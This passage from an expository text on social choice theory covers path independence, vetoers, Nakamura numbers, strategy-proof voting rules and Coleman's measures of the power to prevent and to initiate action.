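The five-member committee fails this test. Suppose it ranks x above y and y above z, but ranks x level with z. If it compares y with z first, y survives and then loses to x, so the committee chooses x alone. If it compares x with y first, x survives and then ties with z, so the committee chooses both. A supporter of z would therefore want the committee to compare x with y first.

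Path independence doesn't require choices to come from a ranking, so it might seem to offer a way round Gibbard's theorem. Suppose one voter ranks the options a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a, and the group chooses each voter's favourite among the available options. It chooses both options from {a, b} and both from {b, c}, but only a and c from {a, b, c}. These choices are path-independent, but no ranking explains them, because b is chosen when paired with either a or c but not when all three are available.

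Blair, Bordes, Kelly and Suzumura proved that there is still a vetoer if the group's choices are always path-independent. For any two options x and y, if this voter prefers x to y, then x is among the options chosen from {x, y}. The result assumes a finite number of voters, at least three, and at least three options. Voters may have any rankings. If everyone prefers x to y, the group must choose only x from {x, y}, and its choice from {x, y} may depend only on how the voters compare those two.

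The proof shows that path independence makes choices between pairs quasi-transitive, which means that if the group chooses only x from {x, y} and only y from {y, z}, it also chooses only x from {x, z}.

1. Divide the three options into {x} and {y, z}. The survivors are x and y, so the group finally chooses x alone.
2. Divide them into {x, y} and {z}. The survivors are x and z, and path independence requires the same final choice.
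3. The group must therefore choose x alone from {x, z}.

Gibbard's argument about the smallest decisive coalition then applies to these pairwise choices, and each of its members has a veto.

The same four economists also tried a weaker requirement, the *Chernoff condition*, which requires that an option the group chooses from a set also be among its choices from any subset that contains that option. The committee satisfies this condition. But with at least four voters, the Chernoff condition, together with the other assumptions and positive responsiveness, again implies that there is a vetoer.

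### Combining the voters' choices

In all these results the voters have rankings, even when the group does not. Kretz and Puppe (2025), in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*, start from voters' choices instead. Each voter chooses one or more options from every available set, and the group combines these choices. Whether the group chooses an option from a set may depend only on which voters choose it from that set, and additional support must never count against it. If all the voters make the same choices from every set, the group makes them too.

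With at least three options, which rules remain depends on how consistent the voters' and the group's choices must be. If both must follow from pairwise comparisons without cycles, only dictatorships are possible. If both must be path-independent, there is an oligarchy, and the group chooses every option that at least one oligarch chooses. Each oligarch can therefore veto the group's rejection of an option.

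Kretz and Puppe doubt that Gibbard's oligarchic rules are independent in this sense. In the earlier example, one voter ranks the options a, b, c and the other ranks them c, b, a. Under the Pareto extension rule, the group chooses all three options, including b, which neither voter would choose. If the second voter's ranking changes to c, a, b, both voters prefer a to b, and the group drops b. The second voter would still choose only c from the three, so the group's choice must depend on other information about that voter's preferences.

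This objection does not show that Gibbard's rules violate Arrow's own condition, which lets the group use the voters' full rankings of the available options. Kretz and Puppe accept that their version of independence is much stronger than Arrow's. Theirs would suit a group that asks each voter only for a choice from the available options.

They also found rules without vetoers, but these give up path independence. If the group must always choose something, and must treat all voters alike and all options in each set alike, it has to choose every option that reaches a quota of supporters. The quota must be low enough that at least one option always reaches it. With five voters and three options, the quota can be two votes but not three, since the votes might split two, two and one.

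Suppose that the quota is two, whether the group is choosing among three options or between two. Three voters rank the options x, y, z, one ranks them y, x, z, and one ranks them z, y, x. When all three options are available, only x reaches the quota, so the group chooses x alone. But if the group first chooses between y and z, only y reaches the quota. In the final choice between x and y, three voters support x and two support y, so the group chooses both.

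## How many options can a rule handle before someone must hold a veto?

The five-member committee avoids cycles however many options it considers, but it has two vetoers. Majority rule gives nobody a veto, but it can produce a cycle with three options. Other rules fall between these two. For example, if a group of four needs three votes to rank one option above another, nobody has a veto, and a cycle needs at least four options.

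In 1979 the game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura showed how to find this limit for any simple game. The *Nakamura number* of a game is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. If a game has a vetoer, no such collection exists, and the number is infinite.

| Rule | Nakamura number | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Four voters, where a coalition needs one of the first two and one of the last two | 2 | Two winning coalitions can be completely separate |
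| Majority rule with five voters | 3 | Any two majorities overlap, but {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 4} have no common member |
| Three votes out of four | 4 | Each winning coalition leaves out at most one voter, so it takes four of them to leave out everyone |
| The five-member committee | Infinite | Members 1 and 2 belong to every winning coalition |

### Nakamura's theorem

Nakamura proved that, with a finite number of options, the core contains at least one option in every profile if and only if there are fewer options than the Nakamura number. *On the Existence of the Core of a Characteristic Function Game* (Ishikawa and Nakamura, 1979) gives a simpler proof, which the argument below follows.

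Suppose first that there are at least k options, where L₁, L₂, …, L_k are winning coalitions with no common member. Arrange k of the options, x₁, x₂, …, x_k, in a circle. Every voter is outside at least one of the coalitions, so we can choose one such coalition for each voter. If it is L₁, the voter ranks x₂ first, continues round the circle and ranks x₁ last. If it is L₂, the voter starts with x₃ and ends with x₂, and so on. Each voter then prefers every option in the circle to the next one, except for the option they rank last. Only voters outside L₁ rank x₁ last, so everyone in L₁ prefers x₁ to x₂. Similarly, everyone in L₂ prefers x₂ to x₃, and so on round to L_k, where everyone prefers x_k to x₁. If all voters rank any remaining options below these k, then for every option there is another that some winning coalition prefers, so the core is empty.

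With four voters, four options and three votes required, the construction gives these rankings:

| Voter | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d |
| 2 | b, c, d, a |
| 3 | c, d, a, b |
| 4 | d, a, b, c |

Everyone but voter 2 prefers a to b, everyone but voter 3 prefers b to c, everyone but voter 4 prefers c to d, and everyone but voter 1 prefers d to a.

Suppose the core is empty in some profile with m options. Then, from any option, we can keep moving to another that a winning coalition prefers to the current one. Since there are only m options, we must eventually return to an earlier one, which gives a cycle of at most m steps, each backed by a winning coalition. A voter who belonged to all these coalitions would have circular preferences, which no ranking allows. The coalitions therefore have no common member, so the Nakamura number is at most m. It follows that the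 core is never empty when there are fewer options than the Nakamura number.

The theorem shows when the core can be empty, but not how likely that is. In the example with four voters and four options, the core is empty only when the rankings form a circle like the one in the table. This happens in 144 of the 331,776 possible profiles, so if all profiles are equally likely, the chance of an empty core is 1 in 2,304. For majority rule with three voters and three options, the chance is 1 in 18.

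With infinitely many options, even a dictator cannot guarantee a choice. If the options are the whole numbers, for example, a dictator who always prefers a larger number has no favourite. *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* avoids this problem by assuming that each voter has a favourite among the available options. The core is then never empty if and only if there are fewer options than the Nakamura number, even when there are infinitely many options. Voters' preferences may contain cycles, as long as the cycles don't involve their favourites.

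### Voters, options and stalemates

In any game without a vetoer, each voter is missing from at least one winning coalition. Choosing one such coalition for each voter gives a collection with no common member, so the Nakamura number is at most the number of voters. A group with at least as many options as voters therefore needs a vetoer to guarantee a nonempty core. For example, a nine-member committee that sets a budget to the nearest dollar has far more options than voters.

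The size of the smallest winning coalition also limits how many options a rule can handle without a vetoer. If nobody has a veto, each member of that coalition is missing from some other winning coalition. So if three people can win, they and the coalitions that exclude each of them make at most four winning coalitions with no common member, and the rule can handle at most three options.

Rules without stalemates, where one side of every split wins, can handle even fewer options. In the proof of Arrow's theorem, such a rule had a dictator whenever any three winning coalitions shared a member. A proper and strong game without a dictator must therefore have three winning coalitions with no common member. Its Nakamura number is exactly 3, so it can handle only two options. To handle three or more without a vetoer, a rule has to allow splits in which neither side wins.

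### How large a majority is enough?

Suppose that any q of n voters can win, where q is more than half of n but less than n. Each winning coalition then leaves out at most n − q voters. For k winning coalitions to have no common member, every voter must be left out of at least one of them, which is possible exactly when k(n − q) ≥ n. The Nakamura number is the smallest such k, which is n/(n − q) rounded up to a whole number.

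With m options, the core is never empty exactly when m(n − q) < n. Since these are whole numbers, this is the same as m(n − q) ≤ n − 1, or

m ≤ ⌊(n − 1)/(n − q)⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For 100 voters, this gives:

| Votes needed to win | Nakamura number | Most options with a guaranteed core | Voters needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 3 | 2 | 50 |
| 67 | 4 | 3 | 34 |
| 76 | 5 | 4 | 25 |
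| 90 | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| 99 | 100 | 99 | 2 |
| 100 | Infinite | Any finite number | 1 |

With 100 voters, a two-thirds majority rule, which requires 67 votes, can handle three options. Raising the requirement to 75 votes makes blocking easier but still doesn't let the rule handle a fourth. To guarantee a non-empty core with m options, the rule must let any group with at least 1/m of the voters block. As the number of options grows, smaller groups can block, until each voter can block alone and so holds a veto.

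Counting first preferences also explains the limit. Suppose the group rejects an option whenever at least q voters would rather have something else, even if they disagree about what. An option survives this test if more than n − q voters rank it first. When m(n − q) < n, the m options cannot all have n − q first places or fewer, so at least one survives. With 100 voters, three options and 67 votes required, some option always has at least 34 first places. *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* proves that this stricter test has the same limit for every simple game, although it can reject options that are in the core.

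The required majority can also differ from one option to another. Let h(x) be the number of votes that x needs to defeat any other option. Ishikawa and Nakamura show, in a result they credit to Polishchuk, that the core is never empty if and only if the sum of n − h(x) over all the options is less than n. With 100 voters and three options, each option could need 67 votes, since 33 + 33 + 33 = 99. Lowering the requirement for one option to 51 would mean raising the requirement for the others, for example to 75 each, since 49 + 25 + 25 = 99.

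### Do other ways of choosing avoid the limit?

A group could choose by some method other than the core. Packel showed that this does not help if the group wants to keep the same preventing sets. The results cover any social choice rule that respects unanimous preferences.

Suppose k preventing sets have no common member and there are at least k options. The voters could then have the circular rankings from Nakamura's proof. Each preventing set would rule out one option in the circle, and unanimity would rule out every option outside it. The rule would have nothing left to choose, which is impossible. So the smallest number of preventing sets with no common member must be greater than the number of options.

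This leads to Packel's first theorem, that if there are at least as many options as voters, all the preventing sets share at least one member. They form a *prefilter*, which is like a filter except that the overlap of two of its coalitions need not belong to it. The committee's seven winning coalitions are a prefilter but not a filter. If there are fewer options than voters, the preventing sets need not share a member. With three options, for example, any three voters out of four can form a preventing set, and so can any five out of seven.

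Packel's second theorem says that if any q of the n voters form a preventing set, there can be at most ⌊(n − 1)/(n − q)⌋ options. Nakamura's theorem gives the same limit for the core. Equivalently, the number of options m must satisfy m(n − q) < n. With 100 voters and q = 67, the limit is three options, so with four, no method of choosing can let every group of 67 voters keep out whichever option its members agree is worse than another.

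The third theorem adds a condition called *binary independence*. If a rule chooses x but not y in one profile, it must not choose y in any other profile where each voter compares x and y as in the first. With at least three options, the preventing sets then form a filter, so the overlap of any two preventing sets is also a preventing set.

To see why, take any profile in which everyone in the overlap prefers x to y. Move x, y and a third option z to the top of every ranking without changing anyone's comparison of x and y. Voters who belong to both C and D rank the three x, z, y. The other members of C put z below x, and the other members of D put z above y. C then rules out z, D rules out y, and unanimity rules out every other option, which leaves only x. By binary independence, the rule does not choose y in the original profile either.

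With finitely many voters, there is then a smallest preventing set that needs no outside support, as in the oligarchies that quasi-transitivity produces. But binary independence is a strong condition, and the committee's core violates it. Suppose members 1 and 2 rank three options x, z, y, member 3 ranks them y, x, z, and members 4 and 5 rank them z, y, x. Members 1, 2 and 3 prefer x to z, and members 1, 2, 4 and 5 prefer z to y, so only x is in the core. If everyone moves z to the bottom, y joins x in the core, although every member still ranks x and y in the same order. The committee's comparison of each pair still depends only on how members rank that pair, as Arrow's independence requires, but Packel's condition also excludes effects that pass through a third option.

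### When does a common member have a veto?

The corresponding result for social preference rules goes back to the economist Donald Brown. If the group preference is always acyclic and there are at least as many options as voters, the decisive coalitions have a collegium. The proof again uses circular rankings, so it needs unrestricted domain but not independence. In *Acyclicity, anonymity, and prefilters*, Bossert and Cato (2020) credit Brown and Jeffrey Banks with connecting prefilters to acyclic group preferences under weak Pareto.

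Without further conditions, though, a member of the collegium is not necessarily a vetoer. Under the Borda count with five voters and five options, even four voters who agree are not decisive, because they might all rank x just above y while the fifth ranks y first and x last, which makes the two options tie. Only the coalition of all five is decisive, so everyone belongs to the collegium. Yet nobody has a veto, because when one voter prefers x and the other four rank y far above x, the group can rank y above x even though those four are not a decisive coalition.

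*Social Decision Functions and the Veto* (Blau and Deb, 1977) shows that some voter can veto every pairwise decision if the group preference is always acyclic and there are at least as many options as voters. The result assumes independence, neutrality between the options, and *monotonicity*, which here means that extra support never harms an option. It does not require weak Pareto.

The result also covers larger electorates. If the voters are divided into as many groups as there are options, at least one group must have a joint veto. If none did, then for each group there would be a profile in which all its members prefer x to y but the whole electorate ranks y above x. By monotonicity, the electorate would still rank y above x if everyone outside the group preferred y to x. By independence and neutrality, those outsiders would win on every other pair too. There would then be as many winning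 coalitions as options, each leaving out a different group, and no voter would belong to all of them. Nakamura's construction would therefore produce a cycle. For example, if 100 voters have five options and the rule treats all voters equally, any 20 of them must be able to block.

When a vetoer is indifferent between the options, the others decide, and the same argument applies to them. So a second voter must have a veto whenever the first is indifferent, a third whenever the first two are, and so on. Blau and Deb describe the result as a hierarchy that includes every voter.

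Neutrality is a natural requirement in an election but not in every decision. For example, a constitution may set different requirements for ordinary laws and amendments. Blair and Pollak dropped neutrality and monotonicity, keeping only acyclicity, unrestricted domain, independence and weak Pareto. They found that someone still holds a veto, but over only some pairs of options. The share of pairs it covers approaches one as the number of options grows.

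Three voters can avoid giving anyone a complete veto if they decide between a and b by majority and rank any other two options only when they are unanimous. This rule cannot produce a cycle. If a majority preferred a to b, a cycle would need unanimous preferences leading from b back to a, but then everyone would prefer b to a. Nobody can veto the decision between a and b, but each voter can veto the ranking of every other pair, which means 5 of the 6 pairs with four options and 44 of the 45 with ten. The group could also use majority rule for a second, separate pair, because any two majorities share a voter. A third separate pair would make a cycle possible, because three majorities may have no voter in common.

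*Acyclic choice and group veto* (1985) extends the theorems of Blau and Deb and of Blair and Pollak to vetoes held by coalitions, which removes the need for more options than voters.

Even with only three options, a rule may have to give someone a veto if it must also be reasonably sensitive to changes of opinion. Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein required that one voter be able to break any tie. *Limits of acyclic voting* (Duggan 2016) requires only that a tie breaks when roughly a third of the voters reverse their preference in the same direction. Together with acyclicity, independence and the Pareto condition, this is enough to give some voter a veto. The 67-vote rule nearly meets these conditions without a vetoer. It has no cycles with three options, and if none of the 100 voters is indifferent, 33 of them can always break a tie by changing sides.

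### Restricting preferences instead of power

These theorems assume that voters could have any preferences. If their preferences have enough in common, the profiles that produce cycles may never occur, and nobody needs a veto.

Suppose a town is choosing a library budget, and whenever one resident prefers a larger budget to a smaller one, so does everyone who values the library more. If the number of residents is odd and nobody is indifferent, majority rule ranks any two budgets as the resident with the middle valuation does, because everyone on one side of that resident agrees with them, and together they form a majority. The majority ranking therefore has no cycles, even with 1,000 possible budgets. The middle resident always gets their way, but only because of the others' preferences. If all the others came to prefer a budget that the middle resident opposed, the middle resident could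 not veto it.

Demange (2023), in *Stable outcomes in simple cooperative games*, extends this reasoning to every proper simple game. Each voter has a characteristic, which is a point in a network, and one point is between two others if it lies on a shortest path joining them. There are two conditions:

- *Preferences are intermediate.* If people at two points both prefer x to y, so does anyone at a point between them.
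- *The network is median.* For any three points, exactly one point is between each pair of them. Lines, trees and rectangular grids have this property, but a ring of three or five points does not.

Whenever a winning coalition prefers x to y, the points at which a person would prefer x to y form a set. Since the game is proper, any two winning coalitions share a voter, whose position lies in both coalitions' sets, so any two of these sets overlap. In a median network, this guarantees a point that belongs to all of them. With three sets, for example, we can choose one point from the overlap of each pair, and the median of these three points lies in every set. A person at the common point would share all of the group's strict preferences, so those preferences cannot contain a cycle.

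Nakamura's theorem rules out cycles by requiring the winning coalitions to share an actual voter. Under Demange's conditions, a voter who agrees with all the coalitions need only be possible. Condorcet's three-voter example does not meet these conditions, because nobody could agree with all three majorities.

The two conditions are restrictive outside simple settings like the library. If people want a public facility as close to home as possible, their preferences are intermediate on a road network without loops, but with loops at least one of the conditions usually fails. If policies differ in two dimensions and people prefer whichever is nearest to their ideal point, their preferences are intermediate, but the plane is not a median space, and majority cycles can return. Characteristics such as owning a home or having a job form a median network, but if nobody is indifferent, preferences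 are intermediate only if each comparison between two options depends on at most one characteristic. For example, if homeowners and renters disagree about x and y, having a job cannot affect anyone's preference between them.

A better-known restriction, *single-peaked* preferences, orders the options instead of the voters. On a tree of options, a voter's preferences are single-peaked if they decline along every path away from the voter's favourite. With such preferences, majority rule always has a non-empty core, but it may still produce cycles among the other options. In an example from Demange, one option is at the centre of a tree and three others branch off it. Three voters all rank the centre first and rank the other three as in Condorcet's example. The centre is in the core, but if it becomes unavailable, the core is empty.

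## What do preventing sets show about honest voting?

The theorems so far take the voters' rankings as given, but voters can have reasons to misreport them. In the Roman Senate, Pliny the Younger called for a plurality vote on whether to acquit, banish or execute a group of defendants. In Grossi's version, 102 senators prefer acquittal, then banishment, then execution; 101 prefer banishment, then acquittal, then execution; and 100 prefer execution, then banishment, then acquittal. If everyone votes honestly, acquittal wins, which is the worst result for the 100 who prefer execution. They voted for banishment instead, and it won.

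The Borda count is also open to misreporting. The French Academy of Sciences tried it and gave it up for this reason. Borda, a member, replied, "My scheme is intended for only honest men."

A rule f that always chooses exactly one option is *strategy-proof* if no voter can ever get a better result by misreporting their preferences. In symbols, there is no profile (P₁, …, Pₙ), voter i and false ballot Pᵢ′ such that i prefers f(P₁, …, Pᵢ′, …, Pₙ) to f(P₁, …, Pₙ). The definition assumes that voters know how everyone else will vote, which is realistic in a small committee but a worst case in a large election.

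Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that very few rules pass this test. When there are finitely many voters and at least three options, each of which wins in at least one profile, a rule is strategy-proof if and only if it has a dictator, which here means a voter whose favourite always wins.

In 1981, Monjardet and colleagues gave a proof based on which coalitions can prevent an option from winning. The version below assumes that no voter ranks two options as tied.

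### From honesty to monotonicity

Under a strategy-proof rule, a winner x keeps winning when voters change their ballots, as long as every option a voter ranked below x stays below x on that voter's new ballot. In particular, if only voter i changes their ballot in this way, no other option z can replace x as the winner.

- If the old ballot put z above x, a voter with those preferences would gain by submitting the new ballot.
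- If the old ballot put x above z, so does the new one. A voter whose true preferences match the new ballot would gain by submitting the old one.

Either way, someone would have a reason to lie, so x still wins. Changing the ballots one at a time extends this result to any number of voters. Eitan Muller and Satterthwaite called the property *strong positive association* in 1977.

The converse also holds, as *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) shows. Suppose w wins when voter i is honest, but i can get a better option z by lying. Now suppose i instead submits the honest ballot with z moved to the top. No option has moved above z compared with the false ballot, so z wins. No option has moved above w compared with the honest ballot, because z was already above it, so w wins too. Only one of them can win, so i could not have gained by lying.

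Muller's 1982 comment proved that the monotonicity condition of Monjardet and colleagues is equivalent to strong positive association, although they had thought the two were different. Their condition looks stronger because it concerns only one rival at a time. If everyone who preferred the winner x to y still does, y cannot win, even if x has lost support against every other option.

In one direction, if every voter who preferred x to any given rival still does, monotonicity rules out every rival, so x wins. For the other direction, suppose x wins in profile P and y wins in profile P′, although everyone who preferred x to y in P still does in P′. Move x and y into the top two places on every ballot in P′, without changing their order. Option y still wins, because it has not dropped below any option it was above in P′. But x must win too, because it is now above every option except y on every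 ballot, and everyone who preferred it to y in P still does. This is impossible, since x and y cannot both win.

Muller concluded that the 1981 result linking monotonicity to strategy-proofness follows from the 1977 theorem. The newer condition is still more useful for studying power, because it identifies a coalition that can prevent an alternative y from being chosen.

### From monotonicity to a dictator

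The proof constructs profiles where the winner is certain but only the members of a particular coalition prefer it to some rival. By monotonicity, that coalition can then keep the rival from winning in any profile if its members all prefer the same option to the rival.

1. *All the voters together are a preventing set.* Each option x wins in some profile. If everyone prefers x to y in another profile, x has kept all its supporters against y, so y cannot win.

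2. *Power over one pair extends to every pair.* Suppose coalition C can keep y out by preferring x. Put x, y and z at the top of every ballot, in the order x, y, z for C's members and y, z, x for everyone else. C keeps y out, and unanimous preferences keep out z and everything lower. So x wins, although only C's members prefer it to z, and C can therefore keep z out by preferring x. If C's members instead rank the three z, x, y, then z wins, although only they prefer it to y. Replacing one option at a time covers every pair, as in the proof of Arrow's theorem.

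3. *One side of every split is a preventing set.* Let C's members rank x first and y second, and let everyone else rank y first and x second. Unanimous preferences rule out everything else. Whichever of the two wins, only one side prefers it to the other option, so that side is a preventing set. The other side cannot be one too, because any two preventing sets share a member.

4. *The overlap of two preventing sets, C and D, is a preventing set.* Use these rankings:

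| Voters | Top three options, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| In both C and D | x, z, y |
| In D only | z, y, x |
| Everyone else | y, x, z |

Everyone in C prefers x to z, so z cannot win. Everyone in D prefers z to y, so y cannot win. That leaves x, which only the voters in the overlap prefer to y.

The preventing sets therefore form an ultrafilter. With finitely many voters, this means that one voter alone is a preventing set. That voter can block every option except their favourite, so the rule always chooses their favourite.

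*A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2018) instead finds the dictator by shrinking a group of voters down to one. If a group of two or more voters can force the choice of their shared favourite, some smaller group within it can too.

Suppose the five-member committee must choose one option from its core. If member 1 makes the final choice, nobody has a reason to lie, but only because member 1's favourite is always in the core and therefore always wins. Any method that does not make someone a dictator will sometimes let a member gain by lying.

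### Infinitely many voters

The last step of the proof needs a finite number of voters. Mihara (2001), in *Existence of a Coalitionally Strategyproof Social Choice Function*, constructs a rule without a dictator for infinitely many voters, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The rule applies only to profiles in which the supporters of each option form a "describable" coalition. Descriptions are finite strings of letters, so these coalitions can be put in a list.

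Mihara goes down the list and accepts a coalition if infinitely many of its members also belong to every coalition accepted so far. The rule chooses x if the voters who rank x first form an accepted coalition. Exactly one option always meets this condition because the accepted coalitions form an ultrafilter.

No coalition can gain by lying under this rule, even if it has infinitely many members. Suppose a lie changes the winner from x to y. The voters who honestly rank x first form an accepted coalition, and so do those who report y as their favourite. These two coalitions overlap, so some voters lied and got y instead of their favourite, x.

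Mihara considers lies by coalitions, not just by individuals, because in one interpretation of an infinite electorate, one person can misreport for many "voters" at once. Each voter is a person in a particular state of the world, and nobody yet knows which state is the true one. If each of finitely many people can distinguish only finitely many states, someone's preferences in one group of states determine the whole choice, so there is again a kind of dictator.

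### When the committee can choose several options

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to the committee's core, because the core can contain more than one option. But members can still gain by lying. In the earlier example, member 3 truly ranks b first, c second and a last, and the committee chose only a. If member 3 instead reports the ranking c, b, a, the chosen set becomes {a, c}, which member 3 prefers to {a}.

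Packel's fourth theorem generalises the example to rules where the collegium needs outside support to form a preventing set, and where every option is chosen unless a preventing set unanimously prefers another to it. Packel requires that no coalition can ever get a better result for all its members by misreporting their preferences. The theorem's only assumption about how voters compare sets of options is that a voter prefers {x, y} to {y} exactly when they prefer x to y.

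Suppose there are k groups of outsiders, each of which forms a preventing set when it joins the collegium, and no outsider belongs to all k groups. Packel proved that the rule can then fully resist misreporting only if there are at most k options.

To see why, suppose there are more than k options. Arrange k + 1 of them in a circle, z, x₁, x₂, …, x_k, and put any others at the bottom of every ballot. Every voter ranks the options in order round the circle, but voters start at different points. Members of the collegium start at z. Each outsider is missing from at least one group D_j. Outsiders missing from D_k start at x_k, and each of the rest starts at x_j for any group D_j they are missing from.

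Everyone in the collegium and D₁ then prefers z to x₁, everyone in the collegium and D₂ prefers x₁ to x₂, and so on, so the rule chooses only z. If the members of D_k all move x_k to the top of their ballots, every outsider ranks x_k first. The collegium cannot exclude x_k on its own, so the rule chooses both z and x_k. The members of D_k honestly prefer x_k to z, so they all gain.

With D₁ = {4} and D₂ = {3}, this gives exactly the committee's rankings and member 3's lie. In larger examples, the lie may require several voters.

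If a coalition needs q of the n votes, including those of all c members of the collegium, the theorem limits the number of options to

⌊(n − c − 1)/(n − q)⌋ + 1.

The limit is two options for both the five-member committee (n = 5, c = 2, q = 3) and the Security Council (n = 15, c = 5, q = 9). Having vetoers guarantees a non-empty core for any number of options, but it does not guarantee that people will vote honestly.

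Packel adds that the limit disappears if the collegium can win without outside help, as an oligarchy can, provided that voters compare sets in a reasonable way. This result depends heavily on what counts as reasonable. Suppose members 1 and 2 form an oligarchy, where member 1 ranks the options a, b, c and member 2 ranks them c, b, a. The rule chooses all three options. If member 1 reports a, c, b instead, both members seem to prefer c to b, so b drops out. If an even lottery picks the final winner, the chances of a and c each rise from a third to a half. Member 1 gains from this lie if they consider b closer in value to c than to a.

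### Nominators and vetoing groups

In 1977, Jerry Kelly proposed a cautious way to compare sets. A set X is better than a set Y for a voter if every option in X is at least as good as every option in Y, and at least one option in X is better than at least one in Y. By this standard, member 1's lie in the oligarchy is not an improvement, because {a, b, c} contains b, which is better than c. Member 3's lie is an improvement, since both a and c are at least as good as a, and c is better. A committee member can therefore gain by lying even under this cautious standard.

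Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer (2021), in *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions*, asked which rules pass it when voters can rank options as tied. They define three kinds of power for a group whose members all submit the same ranking:

- A *nominating* group can always get at least one of its favourites into the chosen set. A single voter with this power is a *nominator*.
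- A *vetoing* group can always keep out its least favourite option, if it has only one.
- A *decisive* group can limit the choice to its favourites. (This is weaker than being a decisive coalition in Arrow's sense, which needs agreement on only one pair.)

Members 1 and 2, the committee's vetoers, are nominators because no winning coalition can form against either member's favourite. But neither vetoer can always keep out their least favourite, because it may be the other's first choice.

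Suppose a voting rule with at least three options is strategy-proof in Kelly's sense and never chooses an option if another is better for someone and worse for nobody. Then a group is nominating if and only if the voters outside it are not decisive. Blocking sets and winning coalitions are related in the same way.

The proof, in outline, starts with a rule that gives voters no reason to lie. Suppose the rule chooses only a when the members of a group all rank b first and a last and everyone else ranks a first. The group's members cannot change this result by submitting other ballots, because they would prefer any other result and so would have a reason to lie. The other voters cannot change it by reordering the options below a, because they would then gain by switching back. So the voters outside the group can secure a whatever the group does.

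A second lemma covers strategy-proof rules under which each option is the only one chosen in some profile. Under these rules, a group is vetoing if and only if it is decisive. In particular, anyone who can always exclude their own least favourite option is a dictator.

### How indecisive must a rule be?

Brandt and colleagues used these lemmas to show that strategy-proof rules often have to choose very large sets. One result covers rules that depend only on how many voters strictly prefer x to y, for each pair of options. If such a rule is strategy-proof and satisfies the same efficiency condition, every voter is a nominator. One voter whose only favourite is b can then force b into the chosen set, even if the other 999 voters rank a first.

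If one voter were not a nominator, any n − 1 voters would be decisive, because the rule treats everyone alike. Brandt and colleagues show that any n − 2 would then be decisive too, then any n − 3, and so on. Eventually two groups with no voters in common would both be decisive, and they could demand different results.

Another result concerns rules that depend only on the ranks each option receives, as plurality and the Borda count do. With at least four options and three voters, none of these rules can be both strategy-proof and efficient. The problem is already visible with three voters. Let voter 3 rank a above b, c and d, which are tied, and let the others have these rankings:

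| Profile | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Efficiency rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and b tied, above c and d | c and d tied, above a and b | b |
| 2 | a and c tied, above b and d | b and d tied, above a and c | c |
| 3 | a and d tied, above b and c | b and c tied, above a and d | d |

Each option receives the same ranks in all three profiles, so the rule must choose the same set each time. The only option left for that set is a, which is never one of voter 2's favourites. But strategy-proofness would again make every voter a nominator.

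If there are at least four voters and three options, and each option wins alone in some profile, a strategy-proof rule also cannot always exclude a *Condorcet loser*, an option that loses to every other by majority. If it did, every majority would be a vetoing group, and so a decisive one. Brandt and colleagues derive a contradiction from this.

A strategy-proof rule need not let every voter nominate. The paper describes one that is efficient and treats voters equally, but can overrule a lone dissenter when all the others agree on a favourite. It is an open question how large a group such a rule can overrule, or must be able to overrule, although a lemma in the paper shows that any majority is nominating under such a rule.

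### What changes without ties

If voters must submit strict rankings, more decisive rules can pass Kelly's test. One is the *top cycle*, which chooses the smallest set whose members all beat every option outside it by majority. Using a somewhat more demanding test than Kelly's, Brandt and Lederer (2021) prove in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* that it is the only strategy-proof rule that is based on majority margins, can choose any set of options, and gives the same result when every ballot is duplicated.

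In one example with five voters, two rank the options a, b, c, two rank them c, a, b, and the fifth ranks them b, c, a. Plurality chooses a and c, but if the fifth voter reports c, b, a instead, it chooses only c, which is clearly better for that voter. The top cycle contains all three options, and the same lie reduces it to c. This does not count as a successful lie, because it removes the voter's favourite as well as the worst option. But if the winner would otherwise be drawn at random from all three with equal chances, the voter gains whenever c is closer in value to b than to a.

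A voting rule can also use a lottery to choose the winner. Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, count a lie as successful only if it raises the voter's expected utility for every utility function that fits their ranking. With strict rankings, a rule can pass this test and still come as close to plurality as one likes. For example, it can give each option a chance proportional to the tenth power of its number of first places. If a has 60 first places and b has 40, a has about a 98% chance of winning, compared with 60% if one voter's ballot is drawn at random. If voters can rank options as tied, however, any efficient rule that passes this test and gives all the chosen options equal chances must draw the winner from the favourites of at most two fixed voters.

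Restricting preferences allows rules that treat all voters equally and under which no voter or coalition can gain by lying. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Khare (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains*, consider where to put something unwelcome, such as a landfill, along a line. Each voter has a worst location and, on either side of it, prefers locations further away, so everyone's favourite is one of the two ends. When a strategy-proof rule has to choose a single site, excluding one end is the same as choosing the other.

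If the rule can choose several sites, but only sites that are somebody's favourite, getting one end chosen and keeping the other out become separate decisions. Each end has its own list of winning coalitions, and the lists must ensure that the rule always chooses at least one end. When the rule treats voters equally, the lists reduce to two thresholds. With 100 residents, for example, the rule might choose only the western end if fewer than 34 prefer the eastern one, only the eastern end if at least 67 do, and both otherwise. Forty residents who prefer the eastern end could get it chosen, but they could not keep the western end out.

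## How is the power to prevent measured against the power to act?

Member 1 of the five-member committee can stop any proposal but needs at least two other members to pass one. The sociologist James Coleman measured this difference by counting coalitions. He presented the approach in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968) as an analysis of formal, constitutional power, and the standard version appeared in 1971. According to *Voting Power* (2012), he was perhaps the first to distinguish the power to turn a winning vote into a losing one from the power to turn a losing vote into a winning one.

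Suppose there are n voters and ω winning coalitions. Voter i is pivotal in ηᵢ of these, which means that the coalition would lose if i left it. Coleman's three measures are:

- *The power of a body to act*, A = ω/2ⁿ, which is the share of all coalitions that win.
- *A member's power to prevent action*, ηᵢ/ω, which is the share of winning coalitions in which i is pivotal.
- *A member's power to initiate action*, ηᵢ/(2ⁿ − ω), which is the share of losing coalitions that would win if i joined.

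The same number ηᵢ appears in the last two formulas because whenever i can make a winning coalition lose by leaving, i can make the remaining coalition win by rejoining.

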